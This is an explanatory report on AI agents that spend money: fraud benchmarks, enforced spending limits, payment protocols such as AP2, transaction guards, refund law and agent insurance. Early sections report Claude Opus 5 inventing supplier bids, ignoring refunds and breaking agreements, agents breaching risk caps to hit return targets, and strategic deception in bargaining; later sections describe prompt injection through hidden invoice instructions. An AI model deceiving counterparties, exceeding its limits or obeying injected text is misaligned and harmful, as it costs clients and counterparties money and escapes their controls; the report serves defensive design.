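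Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test by Andon Labs in which an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, dealing with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers demanding refunds. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could reach about $63,000. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs found none of the deceptive or power-seeking behavior it had seen in earlier Claude models, but Opus 4.8 also made much less money than its predecessors, partly because of scam suppliers.

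A later model, Claude Opus 5, was more ruthless and more successful. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that it set a record while inventing supplier bids and ignoring refunds. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that it made a profit of $11,182 and broke 11 agreements with competitors.

In the online store simulation, there was no clear link between how deceptive a model was and how well it avoided fraud. Opus 4.6, which Andon Labs had found to be more deceptive than Opus 4.8, sent 15% of its spending to frauds, compared with 5% for Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.7, which Andon Labs had also found deceptive, sent almost nothing. Each model had only five runs, and the results were noisy.

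The Agent Money Benchmark is stronger evidence against the explanation, because it shows that helpfulness training doesn't always make a model pay dishonest sellers. The models that scored best on it are general-purpose assistants, and they refused nearly every trap. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 come from the same company, yet one refused every repeat charge and the other paid them all. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 20 of the 26 tasks with dishonest sellers, and its successor passed 25.

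However, the people who cheated Claudius were the customers it was there to serve, while the cheats in the benchmark were sellers, and an agent could help its client by refusing them. A tendency to please therefore pushed Claudius toward a bad deal but may have helped the buying agents avoid one. The newest models' near-perfect scores show that they can check a seller's charges, but not that they would keep refusing a bad deal through 140 messages from a friendly customer.

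Helpfulness probably explains the giveaways better than it explains the double payments, which look more like a failure to check receipts. Neither experiment changed only a model's training, so the cause remains uncertain.

### When the agent ignores its own limits

Making agents pursue profit more strongly creates other dangers. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found strategic deception among AI agents that bargained with incomplete information, and warned that it could appear in practice when developers train agents to maximize financial gain. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), six AI agents ran coffee farms, roasters and retailers for 90 simulated days. Whether misconduct occurred depended on both the agent that made a proposal and the agent that received it, so an agent that refuses a crooked deal can prevent some of the harm, while a profit-driven one may take part.

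*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tested eight models in 828 cases where they could break a rule while trading, lending, setting wages or running an online platform. The models broke the rule in 8.5 to 40.6% of the actions they took. When another party, such as a manager or a counterparty, pressured them, the range was 7.8 to 48.1%. These figures measure harm that agents cause, including discrimination and misuse of private data, not how often dishonest counterparties succeed.

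In one of its tests, agents managed investments under a cap on how much they could put into a risky asset. When a user asked the agents to exceed the cap, all eight models refused every time. When the agents had a target for returns and nobody asked them to exceed the cap, two models did so in more than 90% of cases.

In a longer version, the researchers raised the target every ten periods. All eight models obeyed the cap in the first ten periods. In the next ten, when no permitted trade could reach the target, seven of them broke the cap in 90 to 100% of their decisions. None did so when the target stayed the same. A client who tells an agent to risk no more than $1,000 per seller but also demands ever higher profits may find that it ignores the limit even when no seller deceives it. These models were older than the best ones in the Agent Money Benchmark, but a client would be unwise to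 assume that a model good at refusing cheats will also obey a limit on risk.

### What small stakes and simulated sellers leave untested

The simulated sellers in the Agent Money Benchmark followed fixed plans, and most payments were worth a few cents at most, too little to justify a week of work on an attack. For a $4,000 payment, a thief could rent the same model the agent uses and practice on it in private. If each new trick independently had a 2% chance of working, a thief who tried 100 would have an 87% chance of finding at least one that worked.

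A thief who finds a trick that fools one agent could try it on every other agent that runs the same model. Human buyers fall for different tricks, but a thousand agents with the same model and similar instructions may share the same weakness, so a client who spreads money among them may get little protection.

Agents are also largely untested against counterparties that build up trust before cheating. The benchmark's tasks were separate, so no seller could do this over months. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, becoming more careless with money or more alert to tricks. The models in the simulation that Opus 5 won recognized that it was a simulation.

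Reports from real shopping are less reassuring than the best test scores. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) reported that AI tools were steering shoppers to fake stores that scammers had built with AI. Comparing a quote with the list price doesn't protect a buyer in such a store, because the scammer sets both.

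## Spending limits enforced outside the AI agent

A client can limit what a deceived agent loses by having software outside the agent refuse any payment that breaks the client's rules. Suppose the client writes "never pay one seller more than $1,000" in the purchasing agent's instructions. A language model reads those instructions and the seller's messages as one text, so a seller can claim that the client has made an exception, and the agent may believe it. If the client's wallet, bank or broker applies the same rule, any payment over the limit fails even if the agent believes the seller.

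Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a standard for purchases by AI agents. Its *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every language model, including the client's own agent, as a possible attacker and requires ordinary code to do the checking.

An outside limit works only if the agent can't bypass it. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) proposes a control system that keeps the signing keys, the rules and the running totals in a separate program that the agent can't alter. This program reads the recipient and the amount from the transaction it is about to sign, because a deceived agent might report different ones. Some real systems are looser. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) describes the broker tastytrade, which requires a test run before each order but lets the same agent request the test and confirm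 the order. This catches careless mistakes, but an agent acting on a seller's lies will still confirm the order.

### The client's signed mandate

A payment should begin with proof that the client authorized it. Google's AP2 protocol provides this proof in two signed records. The merchant checks the *checkout mandate*, which covers what the agent may buy. The companies that handle the payment check the *payment mandate*, which covers how much the agent may pay and to whom. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reports that more than 60 firms, including Mastercard and PayPal, backed the protocol when Google announced it in September 2025. Google has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body.

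When the client is present, a purchase runs roughly as follows, according to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs a record of the items and the price.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and sends them to a *trusted surface*, a screen that must run without a language model.
3. The client reads the details there, confirms with a fingerprint or similar, and signs.
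4. The company that holds the client's payment details checks the payment mandate and releases a token for this purchase.
5. The merchant compares the checkout mandate with the cart it signed, then takes the payment.
6. The merchant and its payment processor return signed receipts.

Both mandates contain a hash of the same signed cart, so a thief who steals one can't use it for a different purchase.

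An absent client instead signs *open* mandates, which set conditions in advance. For example, they might let the agent buy one batch of data from any of three named sellers, for no more than $400, before Friday. They also name the agent's cryptographic key, so no other agent can use them. Once the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs *closed* mandates for that exact purchase, and the merchant and the payment companies check them against the client's conditions. A merchant that is unsure what the client wants can require the client to approve the purchase personally.

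The open mandates fit single purchases better than staged ones. The rule for matching items doesn't support using one open checkout mandate for several orders, so a client who wants ten batches delivered and paid for one at a time would probably have to sign ten pairs of mandates.

In a dispute, the mandates and receipts show what the client approved, what the merchant promised and what the payment companies accepted. If the agent paid $600 under a $400 limit, they show that someone let through a payment that should have failed. If the agent bought a worthless file for $400, they are less useful to the client. They prove that the client authorized the purchase, which may help the seller more than the client, and they don't show whether the file was any good. AP2 leaves dispute procedures to others, and who bears the loss from an authorized mistake depends on the payment method and the law.

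### Caps and approved payees

A cap on each payment doesn't limit the total spent, so AP2's *Payment Mandate* has separate rules for the size of each payment, the total, the number of payments and the allowed recipients. The right caps depend on how much the client can afford to lose.

Enforcing a cap on total spending requires a running total, and the cap can fail if the wallet checks two payments before recording either. For example, an agent that has spent $600 of a $1,000 daily limit could send two $400 payments at once. Both would pass, and the total would reach $1,400. AESP avoids this by reserving the money in the same step as the check. AP2 instructs the agent not to sign overlapping mandates, but payment companies are allowed, not required, to reject them. This is a weakness because AP2 treats the agent as a possible attacker, so a client should ask whether its provider rejects overlapping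 mandates.

If a $1,000 daily limit resets at midnight, a thief can take $1,000 just before midnight and another $1,000 just after. A rolling 24-hour limit, which AESP uses, prevents this, but the thief can still take the full $1,000 in a few seconds.

A list of approved payees stops an agent from paying a thief the client has never heard of, but it can also raise the total at risk without anyone noticing. If each payee has its own $1,000 cap, five payees put $5,000 at risk and a sixth adds another $1,000. For this reason, Dakota, a payments provider, lets clients add a payee to an agent's mandate only if the mandate also has an overall ceiling. Replacing a payee counts as adding one, because the new payee starts with an unspent budget.

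An agent restricted to approved payees can't deal with strangers. A client could instead let the agent pay anyone up to $10 and require approval of the payee for anything larger. The agent could then place small trial orders with unknown sellers, and the client would need to review only the sellers that delivered. The client would still need to cap the total paid to unapproved sellers, since a cheat can open any number of accounts.

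### Checking what a transaction will do

Besides transferring the stated amount, a blockchain transaction can give a stranger permission to withdraw money later, or exchange the client's coins at a terrible rate. Many wallets therefore simulate a transaction before signing it and show the expected result. Ghosh (2026), in *Proof-Gated Signing*, points out that the simulation reflects the blockchain at the time of the check. An attacker can change something before the transaction takes effect, for instance by replacing the program that runs an exchange.

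Ghosh's guard sits between the agent and the signing key, and works in five steps:

1. It simulates the transaction and records every change to the wallet's balances, permissions and property.
2. It refuses the transaction if money would go to an unapproved personal account, or if an untrusted party would keep permission to withdraw.
3. A *solver*, a program that searches for exceptions to a rule, looks for any price within 0.5% of the quoted one at which the wallet would lose too much. The limits in the test were 3% of the value traded plus $25 for one transaction, and $5,000 for a session.
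4. The guard writes conditions for the final result, and the solver proves that any result meeting them also obeys the client's rules.
5. The wallet carries out the transaction and checks the conditions as a single step. If any condition fails, the blockchain cancels everything except the processing fee.

Suppose the agent exchanges $4,000 of one currency for another, and the simulation shows $3,980 coming back. The guard allows a 1% shortfall, so the wallet must receive at least $3,940.20. If an attacker changes the exchange to pay out $40, the wallet cancels the trade.

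Ghosh tested the guard on 260 scripted scenarios, of which 140 were harmful and 120 legitimate.

| Defense | Harmful scenarios prevented (of 140) | Legitimate scenarios allowed (of 120) | Attackers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 120 | $12.18 million |
| Approved list | 100 | 100 | $558,000 |
| Simulation and solver, without final conditions | 81 | 117 | $855,000 |
| Full guard | 131 | 117 | $42,000 |

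In 50 of the harmful scenarios, the attacker changed something after the check, and simulation missed all 50. With the full guard, the wallet canceled 40 of these transactions, and in the other ten the attacker found no way to profit within the conditions. One version of this attack left the wallet's own balance looking normal. The client paid in a token controlled by the attacker, who raised the token's transfer fee after the check, so the wallet sent the right amount but the payee received only 10 to 70% of it. The guard caught this only because it also checked what the payee received. Ghosh strengthened this protection after an audit found a flaw in the first version.

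In all nine failures, the attacker took about 1.8% of each trade over 20 to 30 trades, staying within the limit for a single transaction. The session limit held the loss to between $4,530 and $4,760, compared with $5,700 to $10,800 without a guard. An attacker who could start a new session would get a new $5,000 limit.

The guard also blocked some legitimate transactions. It refused three large trades whose actual cost of 2.2 to 2.6% was acceptable, because the cost could have exceeded the limit at the worst price in the range. In five longer sessions with 200 harmless transactions, it allowed 183. Four of the refusals were correct, since the agent was trying to withdraw more than it held. Nine others happened because the guard counted ordinary trading fees as losses, and these used up the session limit. When market prices diverged from the guard's price feed, only 155 transactions went through.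 Each check took a fraction of a second and added between 10 cents and about $3 in blockchain fees, at an ether price of $2,500.

On a subset of 120 scenarios, a language model reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, prevented 58% of the attacks, while the guard prevented 93%. Showing the model the simulation helped it spot a fake exchange. But when an attacker planned to replace a real exchange, the model approved the attack in all five cases with the simulation, compared with two of five without it. The model was still useful for identifying risky trades before anything had gone wrong, so a client might use it alongside the guard.

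Ghosh designed both the scenarios and the guard, so these percentages don't predict how the guard would perform against real thieves. Like a smart contract, the guard can't check whether a data file is worth its price.

### When a cap on size doesn't cap the loss

Some orders can lose far more than they cost to place. A put option lets its holder sell 100 shares at a fixed price, and whoever sold the option has to buy them. Suppose an agent sells a put with a fixed price of $100 a share and buys another with a fixed price of $95 to limit its loss, receiving a net $100 for the pair. If the shares become worthless, the agent must buy 100 of them for $10,000 but can resell them for $9,500, so it loses $500 minus the $100 it received, or $400.

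If the agent leaves out the protective option, it can lose $9,900. An attacker can persuade the agent to do this without lying, by publishing commentary that such protection usually expires unused and reduces returns. The order is still a bet that the share price will hold up, and it is no larger than before, so it passes a cap on the number of contracts. If an agent sells an unprotected call option, which obliges it to supply shares at a fixed price, its possible loss is unlimited because the share price can rise indefinitely.

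Wang and Saxena surveyed whether current trading agents prevent such orders. They screened 765 GitHub projects, found 215 options agents, and examined the interfaces that eight brokers offer to AI agents. They then scored 26 systems on 18 safeguards, giving full marks for a safeguard only if something outside the language model enforced it.

| Finding | Systems |
|---|---|
| Can place orders | 22 of 26 |
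| Can trade with no mandatory human step | 17 of 26 |
| Can reach unlimited loss | 13 of 26 |
| Enforce a limit outside the model before an order | 10 of 22 |
| Calculate and enforce a maximum loss before an order | 4 of 22 |
| Verify their news sources or cross-check market data | 0 of 26 |

Six of the eight broker interfaces allowed unlimited losses, and no broker enforced more than three of the 18 safeguards. Two hobby projects with almost no following enforced eight each. Four of the 13 systems that allowed unlimited losses enforced a cap on order size, so such a cap does not necessarily limit total losses.

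The survey scored designs from public code and documentation and didn't attack any live system, so a broker may have protections that it doesn't publish. Wang and Saxena also picked nine of the 26 systems for variety. But the 17 systems in the groups they covered completely look no safer, since 11 of them could reach unlimited loss.

Wang and Saxena argue that the broker should cap the loss when it receives an order. A filter for lies or hidden instructions won't find any in an accurate article, but a broker can calculate an order's worst outcome exactly, whatever persuaded the agent to place it. They recommend that brokers reject any order whose worst loss is unlimited or above the client's cap. The broker should also check each part of the order separately, because a protected position becomes unprotected if only half of it goes through.

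### When a person has to approve

AESP lets a payment go ahead automatically only if it passes eight checks: its size, the time of day, the recipient, the blockchain, the type of transaction, whether it is the first payment under the rule, the balance that would remain, and the budget. If a payment fails any check, AESP sends it to the client's phone with the reason, and the request lapses if the client doesn't answer within 30 minutes. To raise a budget or clear the list of approved recipients, the client must also confirm with a fingerprint or face scan. Otherwise, a seller who couldn't get a payment past the limit could persuade the agent to ask for a higher one.

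Nobody has yet measured how well this works. Wang set a target of blocking at least 90% of unauthorized payments while holding up no more than 5% of legitimate ones, but has published only the plan for the test. Even a good result would be weak evidence about deception. About 950 of the 1,000 planned attacks break one of the eight rules by design, so the test would mostly confirm that the software applies its own rules. The other 50 or so, which pass every check individually, would be more informative.

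If an agent makes 1,000 payments a day and one of them is fraudulent, a 5% false alarm rate means the client would have to review about 50 legitimate payments to find the fraud. People who approve request after request tend to stop reading them, and an attacker can speed this up by triggering dozens of requests before the fraudulent one. AESP has no defense against this yet.

The client can review fewer payments by setting the approval threshold at the amount where a review's expected savings equal its cost. Suppose 1% of payments to new sellers are fraudulent, an attentive client catches 80% of the frauds, and each review costs $2 in time and delay. A review then pays for itself on payments above $250, because 0.01 × 0.8 × $250 is $2. If the client has stopped reading the requests and catches only 10% of the frauds, reviews are worthwhile only above $2,000. A lower threshold can make the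 client less safe if the extra requests make them careless about large payments.

The approval threshold should apply to the total paid to each seller, or a cheat can avoid it by splitting a $1,000 invoice into ten smaller ones. The agent should also ask before taking any step it can't undo, even if the step costs nothing, such as sharing a login or revealing the client's plans. The client can freeze an AESP agent at any time, but freezing it doesn't reverse payments it has already sent or revoke withdrawal permissions it has already granted.

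Whether approval prevents a loss also depends on what the person sees. Interactive Brokers and TradeStation require customers to approve every order from an AI agent, but Wang and Saxena found that unlimited losses were still possible at both. If the agent drops the protective option, the customer sees a routine order that brings in money. Wang and Saxena recommend that the broker calculate the largest possible loss and show it to the customer through a channel the agent doesn't control.

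### Bad purchases that obey every rule

An agent can waste money without breaking any of these limits. It can pay an approved seller $400 for an empty file, or buy the same file twice, and every signature and total will be correct. Spending caps limit the damage, but they depend only on how much the agent spends, not on what it gets. A $1,000 daily cap would let an agent waste $900 every day, even though it would limit an agent buying excellent data to $1,000 a day.

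Ghosh's session limit counts losses instead of spending, which works because currencies have a market price. A data file has none, so a wallet can't detect a loss when it pays. It could instead use AgentValve's method, deducting each payment from an allowance and restoring the amount only when someone other than the agent confirms that the goods were satisfactory. With a $1,000 allowance, an agent that buys two bad $400 batches has $200 left and can't buy a third, which limits its loss to $800. If the allowance doesn't refill with time, a thief gains nothing by spreading small thefts over many weeks. The confirmation has to be reliable, though, and an honest seller who takes a week to deliver will hold up the agent's other purchases.

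## Getting money back: reversals, liability and insurance

A spending limit caps how much a deceived agent can pay out, and the client may still recover some of that money. To do so, the client must find someone who owes it a refund and can pay, and give them convincing evidence before the deadline.

Suppose the purchasing agent prepays $4,000, and a claim for non-delivery has a 75% chance of a full refund. The average loss to a dishonest seller falls to $1,000, so the agent breaks even if the seller is 50% likely to be honest, rather than 80%. If each claim also takes $200 of staff time, the break-even probability rises to 55%.

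Small losses are often unrecoverable in practice. If a claim costs $20 to make and succeeds 75% of the time, it isn't worth making for less than about $27. A seller charging 26 cents a request for worthless data could therefore cheat thousands of clients without any of them losing enough to justify a claim.

### How reversible each kind of payment is

A buyer who pays by card can ask the bank that issued the card to dispute the payment. If the dispute succeeds, the issuer credits the buyer and takes the money back from the seller through the seller's bank, which is called a *chargeback*.

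Once a bank transfer has arrived, the payer's bank can usually only ask for the money back, and the recipient can refuse. Instant transfers arrive within seconds, so the payer has no time to cancel, and a thief can move the money on almost at once. No bank or operator can reverse a confirmed blockchain transfer. Circle can freeze coins of USDC, its digital currency, but freezing them doesn't return them to the victim, and a thief may already have exchanged them.

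| Payment | Who can return the money | Time to act | Who usually bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card | The card issuer, after a dispute | Often about 120 days | The seller |
| Ordinary bank transfer | The payer's bank before settlement, then only the recipient | Hours to a day or so | The payer |
| UK instant transfer to a scammer | The payer's bank, with its own money | 13 months | The two banks, half each |
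| Instant transfer with no reimbursement rule | The recipient | Seconds | The payer |
| Blockchain transfer | The recipient | Seconds to minutes | The payer |

In the UK case, the thief may keep the money, and the banks compensate the victim.

The payment method can therefore matter as much as the seller. The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026) describes a September 2026 report by six banks, including NatWest, ING and Bank of America. The banks warned that AI agents might steer shoppers toward payment methods with weaker protection, or type customers' card details directly into websites. They also said customers didn't know whether anyone would protect them or whom to ask for help.

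Suppose a seller offers an agent a discount on a $4,000 purchase for using a payment method that can't be reversed. If the seller is 90% likely to be honest, and a card dispute would recover the money from a dishonest seller three times out of four, the right to dispute is worth 0.10 × 0.75 × $4,000, or $300. The agent should give up that right only for a discount of more than $300.

### False claims against sellers

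Chargebacks move the loss to the seller, even when the seller has done nothing wrong. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, an analysis by the US law firm Goodwin, explains how this could affect purchases by AI agents. In the US, Regulation Z lets consumers dispute credit card purchases that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. A shopper who simply dislikes what the agent chose has a reason to claim one of those grounds, or to say that the agent exceeded its authority.

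Large merchants can make the company that runs the agent accept some of this risk by contract, but small ones usually lack the bargaining power. A merchant with too many chargebacks may also pay penalties or lose its card processing.

Suppose a data seller spends $300 on a batch, sells it for $400, and pays a $20 fee whenever it loses a dispute. One successful false claim turns a $100 profit into a $320 loss, which cancels the profit on more than three honest sales. If 5% of buyers make successful false claims, the seller has to charge about $422 to earn the same average profit, so every honest buyer pays about $22 more.

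A seller can protect itself by keeping proof of what it delivered, or by accepting only final payments, which puts the risk back on the buyer. Cheats also prefer final payments, so an agent can't tell from a demand for final payment alone whether a seller is planning a theft or has had bad experiences with buyers.

### When an AI agent is deceived into paying

RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 analysis from a London security think tank, describes a hypothetical very small business that lets an AI agent pay routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden instructions to use new bank details, and the agent sends the money. The owner has not clicked on anything or approved the payment.

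UK law offers two routes to a refund, and the owner could fail on both. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank must refund payments the customer did not authorize. But customers can consent in advance, and this owner let the agent pay invoices, so the bank can argue that the owner authorized the payment. The owner can reply that permission to pay an invoice does not include permission to obey instructions hidden in it. RUSI notes that authority to pay existing suppliers using verified bank details is narrower than authority to choose the recipient, and that the rules do not make clear which one a customer grants by setting up an agent.

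The other route covers *authorized push payment* fraud, in which a fraudster tricks someone into sending a bank transfer. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse individuals, charities and very small businesses for this fraud. But the rules define it as deceiving a consumer, and they do not specify what happens when the fraudster deceives only the consumer's software.

According to the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025), the payer's bank must normally reimburse a valid claim within five business days, up to £85,000. It may deduct up to £100, and it recovers half of what it pays from the recipient's bank. On a £900 invoice, the business would get back £800 after the full deduction, and each bank would pay £400. The bank can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, but it must prove the negligence, and it can't use this exception against vulnerable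 customers.

The scheme excludes international payments, cryptocurrency and civil disputes, such as when a legitimate supplier sends defective goods. Whether the bank has to pay therefore depends on whether the supplier was deceitful or incompetent, which a buyer often can't tell from a bad data file.

The rules may change. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* reports that a government consultation in July 2026 asked whether the law on consent and liability needs to change for AI agents. The consultation closed on October 6, according to Buckingham Capital Consulting's *FCA regulatory priorities for payment firms 2026*. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the government is open to legislating. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a formal consultation in December 2026 on the reimbursement scheme.

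**The European Union** applies a similar test of consent under its payment services directive, PSD2, on which the UK's 2017 regulations are based. Linklaters' *Payments in 2026* notes that firms must comply with the directive however they use AI. A bank must refund an unauthorized payment, but it generally need not refund one that a customer was deceived into authorizing. In November 2025, EU negotiators provisionally agreed on new rules that would require payment providers to refund customers deceived by someone posing as their provider. The fraudster in RUSI's example posed as a supplier, so the owner could not claim that refund, though a provider may also be liable if it lacked the required fraud checks.

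**In the United States**, the client usually bears the loss from a bank transfer. Goodwin explains that if a consumer gives an agent the credentials to make payments, the transfers are legally presumed to be authorized, even when the agent exceeds what the consumer intended. For wires and commercial payments, a bank that follows an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith can generally hold the customer responsible for a payment nobody authorized. Credit cards offer a better chance of a refund because the consumer can dispute charges for goods that did not arrive as agreed.

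Digital Royalty's *US Banks Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that Citi, PNC and Citizens told customers in November 2026 that account holders are responsible for what an outside AI agent does in their accounts.

The client may still have a claim against the company that provides the agent, but the law on such claims is much less settled. Goodwin imagines an agent that books a connecting flight that meets all the client's stated limits but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The client could argue that a usable ticket was an obvious condition, and a court would have to decide based on what the client said and what records exist.

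The rule is clearer for human agents. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of someone who is authorized to spend $100 on a delivery, spends $150, and has to pay the extra $50. Software has no money of its own, so the client needs a person or company behind the software to pay.

Good records would help settle such cases. According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorized. PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) reports that the six banks want a record of what the customer requested, what authority they granted, and what happened before and after payment. AP2's signed mandates record some of this information.

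### Canceling a purchase or correcting a mistake

A client can sometimes get money back without proving that anyone cheated. In the UK and the EU, consumers who buy goods online can generally cancel within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. The UK's competition regulator has confirmed that existing consumer law applies to purchases by AI agents, according to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*.

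The right to cancel does not cover business buyers, hotel bookings for set dates, or goods made to order. Consumers also lose it for a digital file if they agree to an immediate download and acknowledge that this ends their right to cancel. An agent that accepts those terms to get the data sooner may give up its client's easiest way to get the money back. The United States has no general right to cancel online purchases. Its federal three-day cooling-off rule mainly covers sales made at the buyer's home or at a seller's temporary location.

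Other rules deal with mistakes. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, someone who orders 100 items instead of 10 by mistake from an automated seller can undo the order if the system gave no chance to catch the error. The buyer must report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have used or benefited from them. EU law requires online sellers to let consumers find and correct input errors before they order.

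These rules protect a person who makes a mistake while using someone else's machine. If the buyer's own AI agent orders 100 items, it's doubtful that the person made the error. Another provision of the US act may suit software better. If the two sides agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and one side skipped it, the side that followed it can undo a mistake that the procedure would have caught. Two agents could agree, for example, that both must confirm any order over $1,000.

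The general law of mistake may offer less help. In 2017 a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, allowed a program belonging to the trading firm B2C2 to sell ether for about 250 times the market price. Quoine canceled the trades the next day. In 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled that Quoine had no right to cancel them. A human trader would probably have noticed that the price was a mistake, but the court looked at what B2C2's programmer knew and expected when writing the program.

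### The Agentic Risk Standard

The Agentic Risk Standard, which Hua and colleagues published in April 2026, has the parties decide before a job begins who will pay if something goes wrong, whereas courts and banks decide afterwards. It separates the provider's fee from any money the client entrusts to the provider. The fee stays in escrow until an evaluator has checked the work. The entrusted money can't stay in escrow because the provider needs it to do the job, so the client can buy cover from an *underwriter*, which takes on a defined risk in return for a *premium*.

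Hua and colleagues illustrate this with a man named Andy, whose AI assistant hires a provider to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars:

1. The assistant offers a fee of 50 cents. The provider asks for $2, and both sides sign the final terms.
2. The assistant locks the $2 in escrow.
3. The provider asks an underwriter to cover the $10. The underwriter agrees, for a premium of 20 cents and $1 of collateral from the provider.
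4. Andy pays the premium, and the provider locks up its $1.
5. The assistant approves the release of the $10, and either Andy or the underwriter approves it too.
6. The provider makes the exchange and submits the bank's receipt.
7. The evaluator compares the receipt with the signed terms.

If the exchange goes well, the provider receives the fee and gets its collateral back. If the provider loses the whole $10 in a way that the policy fully covers, Andy gets back his $2 fee and claims the $10, with $1 coming from the provider's collateral and $9 from the underwriter. He loses only the 20-cent premium. At that price, the underwriter breaks even if about one job in 45 fails completely.

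If the provider refuses to put up collateral or Andy declines the cover, the job can proceed only if Andy personally accepts the whole risk. A dishonest provider therefore can't get around the cover just by persuading the assistant that it's unnecessary.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, quotes Hua as saying that the standard makes protection "deterministic, not probabilistic". The rules for paying a claim are deterministic, but whether Andy gets his money still depends on the evaluator reaching the right verdict and the underwriter having enough to pay.

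### Setting the premium

Hua and colleagues also propose a pricing formula. Let *M* be the money entrusted and *r* the underwriter's estimate of the chance that the job fails. The provider must deposit a share *σ* of the money, where

*σ* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*r* − *m*)))

The share rises with the risk. It reaches one half when *r* equals *m*, and *s* sets how sharply it rises around that point. The premium is

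*r* × (1 − *σ*) × *M* × (1 + *λ*)

The first three terms multiply to give the underwriter's expected loss after using the collateral. The *loading*, *λ*, adds a margin for costs, profit and bad luck. The table shows the results for $4,000 with *m* = 0.20, *s* = 10 and no loading.

| Estimated chance of failure | Provider's collateral | Client's premium |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $730 | $164 |
| 15% | $1,510 | $373 |
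| 40% | $3,523 | $191 |

The riskiest provider's client pays less than the middle provider's client because the collateral covers most of the loss. But a provider that has to deposit $3,523 to handle $4,000 may well turn down the job, whether or not it is honest.

The underwriter's estimate can be wrong in two ways. If the true chance of failure is *p*, the model sets

*r* = *p*(1 − *fn*) + (1 − *p*)*fp*

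where *fn* is the rate at which the underwriter mistakes bad jobs for good ones, and *fp* the rate at which it mistakes good jobs for bad ones. With a true risk of 15%, missing half the bad jobs lowers the estimate to 7.5%. Wrongly flagging a tenth of the good ones, with no other errors, raises it to 23.5%.

### A simulation of 5,000 deals

Hua and colleagues tested the standard on 5,000 simulated jobs in which the client entrusted money to a provider. The typical job involved about $55, but a few much larger ones raised the average to about $112. The chance of failure averaged 15%, and the client lost the whole sum if the job failed. Each client estimated a provider's risk from 100 past jobs, with some added error, and bought cover if its own expected loss exceeded the premium.

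Nine in ten providers agreed to put up a very small deposit, but one in ten agreed when the underwriter wanted the full amount. If a provider refused, half the clients went ahead without cover and the others canceled the job.

With perfect risk estimates and a premium equal to the expected loss, clients bought cover for 45% of jobs, and their average loss was 61% lower than without underwriting. But the underwriter finished $1,412 in debt. A 10% loading on the premium left it with $3,419, and a 60% loading left it with $9,431, its highest final balance. Doubling the premium cut take-up to 13% of jobs and the reduction in losses to 24%.

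Even expensive cover prevented some failures, because the demand for collateral stopped some risky jobs from going ahead. The number of failures fell by 12% to 23% across the loadings, with no clear trend.

The $1,412 debt is weaker evidence than it looks. In this model, a premium equal to the expected loss gives the underwriter an average profit of zero, so the debt came from bad luck. A rough calculation from the stated assumptions suggests that chance alone could easily move the final balance by a couple of thousand dollars either way, so another run might have ended in profit. The result does illustrate why an underwriter needs a margin or a reserve, because one that only breaks even on average will eventually run out of money.

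The 61% figure also leaves out the premiums that clients paid, so their total savings are smaller. If the premium equals the expected loss, clients as a group pay the underwriter as much as it pays out on their claims. They still gain from the providers' collateral and from avoiding some risky jobs, and each client swaps a small chance of a large loss for a small certain cost.

Errors in judging risk did far more damage than a low loading. When the underwriter mistook every bad job for a good one and charged no loading, cover looked cheap and clients took it on 82% of jobs. At high rates of this error, client losses fell by as much as 91%, but the underwriter's debt grew to $67,483. The simulation let the underwriter keep paying claims after its money ran out, which a real underwriter couldn't do. A client offered unusually cheap cover should therefore ask how much money the underwriter has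 to pay claims.

Hua and colleagues invented the parameters without trying to match real failure rates, so the percentages aren't forecasts. The results do show trade-offs in the standard, since a higher premium discourages clients and more collateral discourages providers. They are weak evidence of how the standard would handle deception, because the simulated failures happen at random and no client makes a false claim. A real cheat could behave well until it was handling a large sum, or target clients whose underwriter had misjudged it.

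The simulation also treats failures as independent, which is a risky assumption for an underwriter of AI agents. Suppose an underwriter covers 1,000 agents for $4,000 each, and each has a 2% chance of falling for a scam. If the failures are independent, the underwriter can expect about 20 claims and will rarely see more than 35 (a cost of $140,000). If all the agents run the same model and share one weakness, there may instead be a 2% chance that they all fail together, at a cost of $4 million. The average cost is $80,000 in both cases, but the underwriter needs a far larger reserve in the second.

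### Moral hazard

An insured client has less reason to be careful. Suppose that spending $20 on checks before a $4,000 purchase cuts the chance of fraud from 10% to 2%. The checks reduce an uninsured client's expected loss by $320, so it should run them. A fully insured client saves nothing and may skip them, and the underwriter then has to charge a premium of at least $400 instead of $80.

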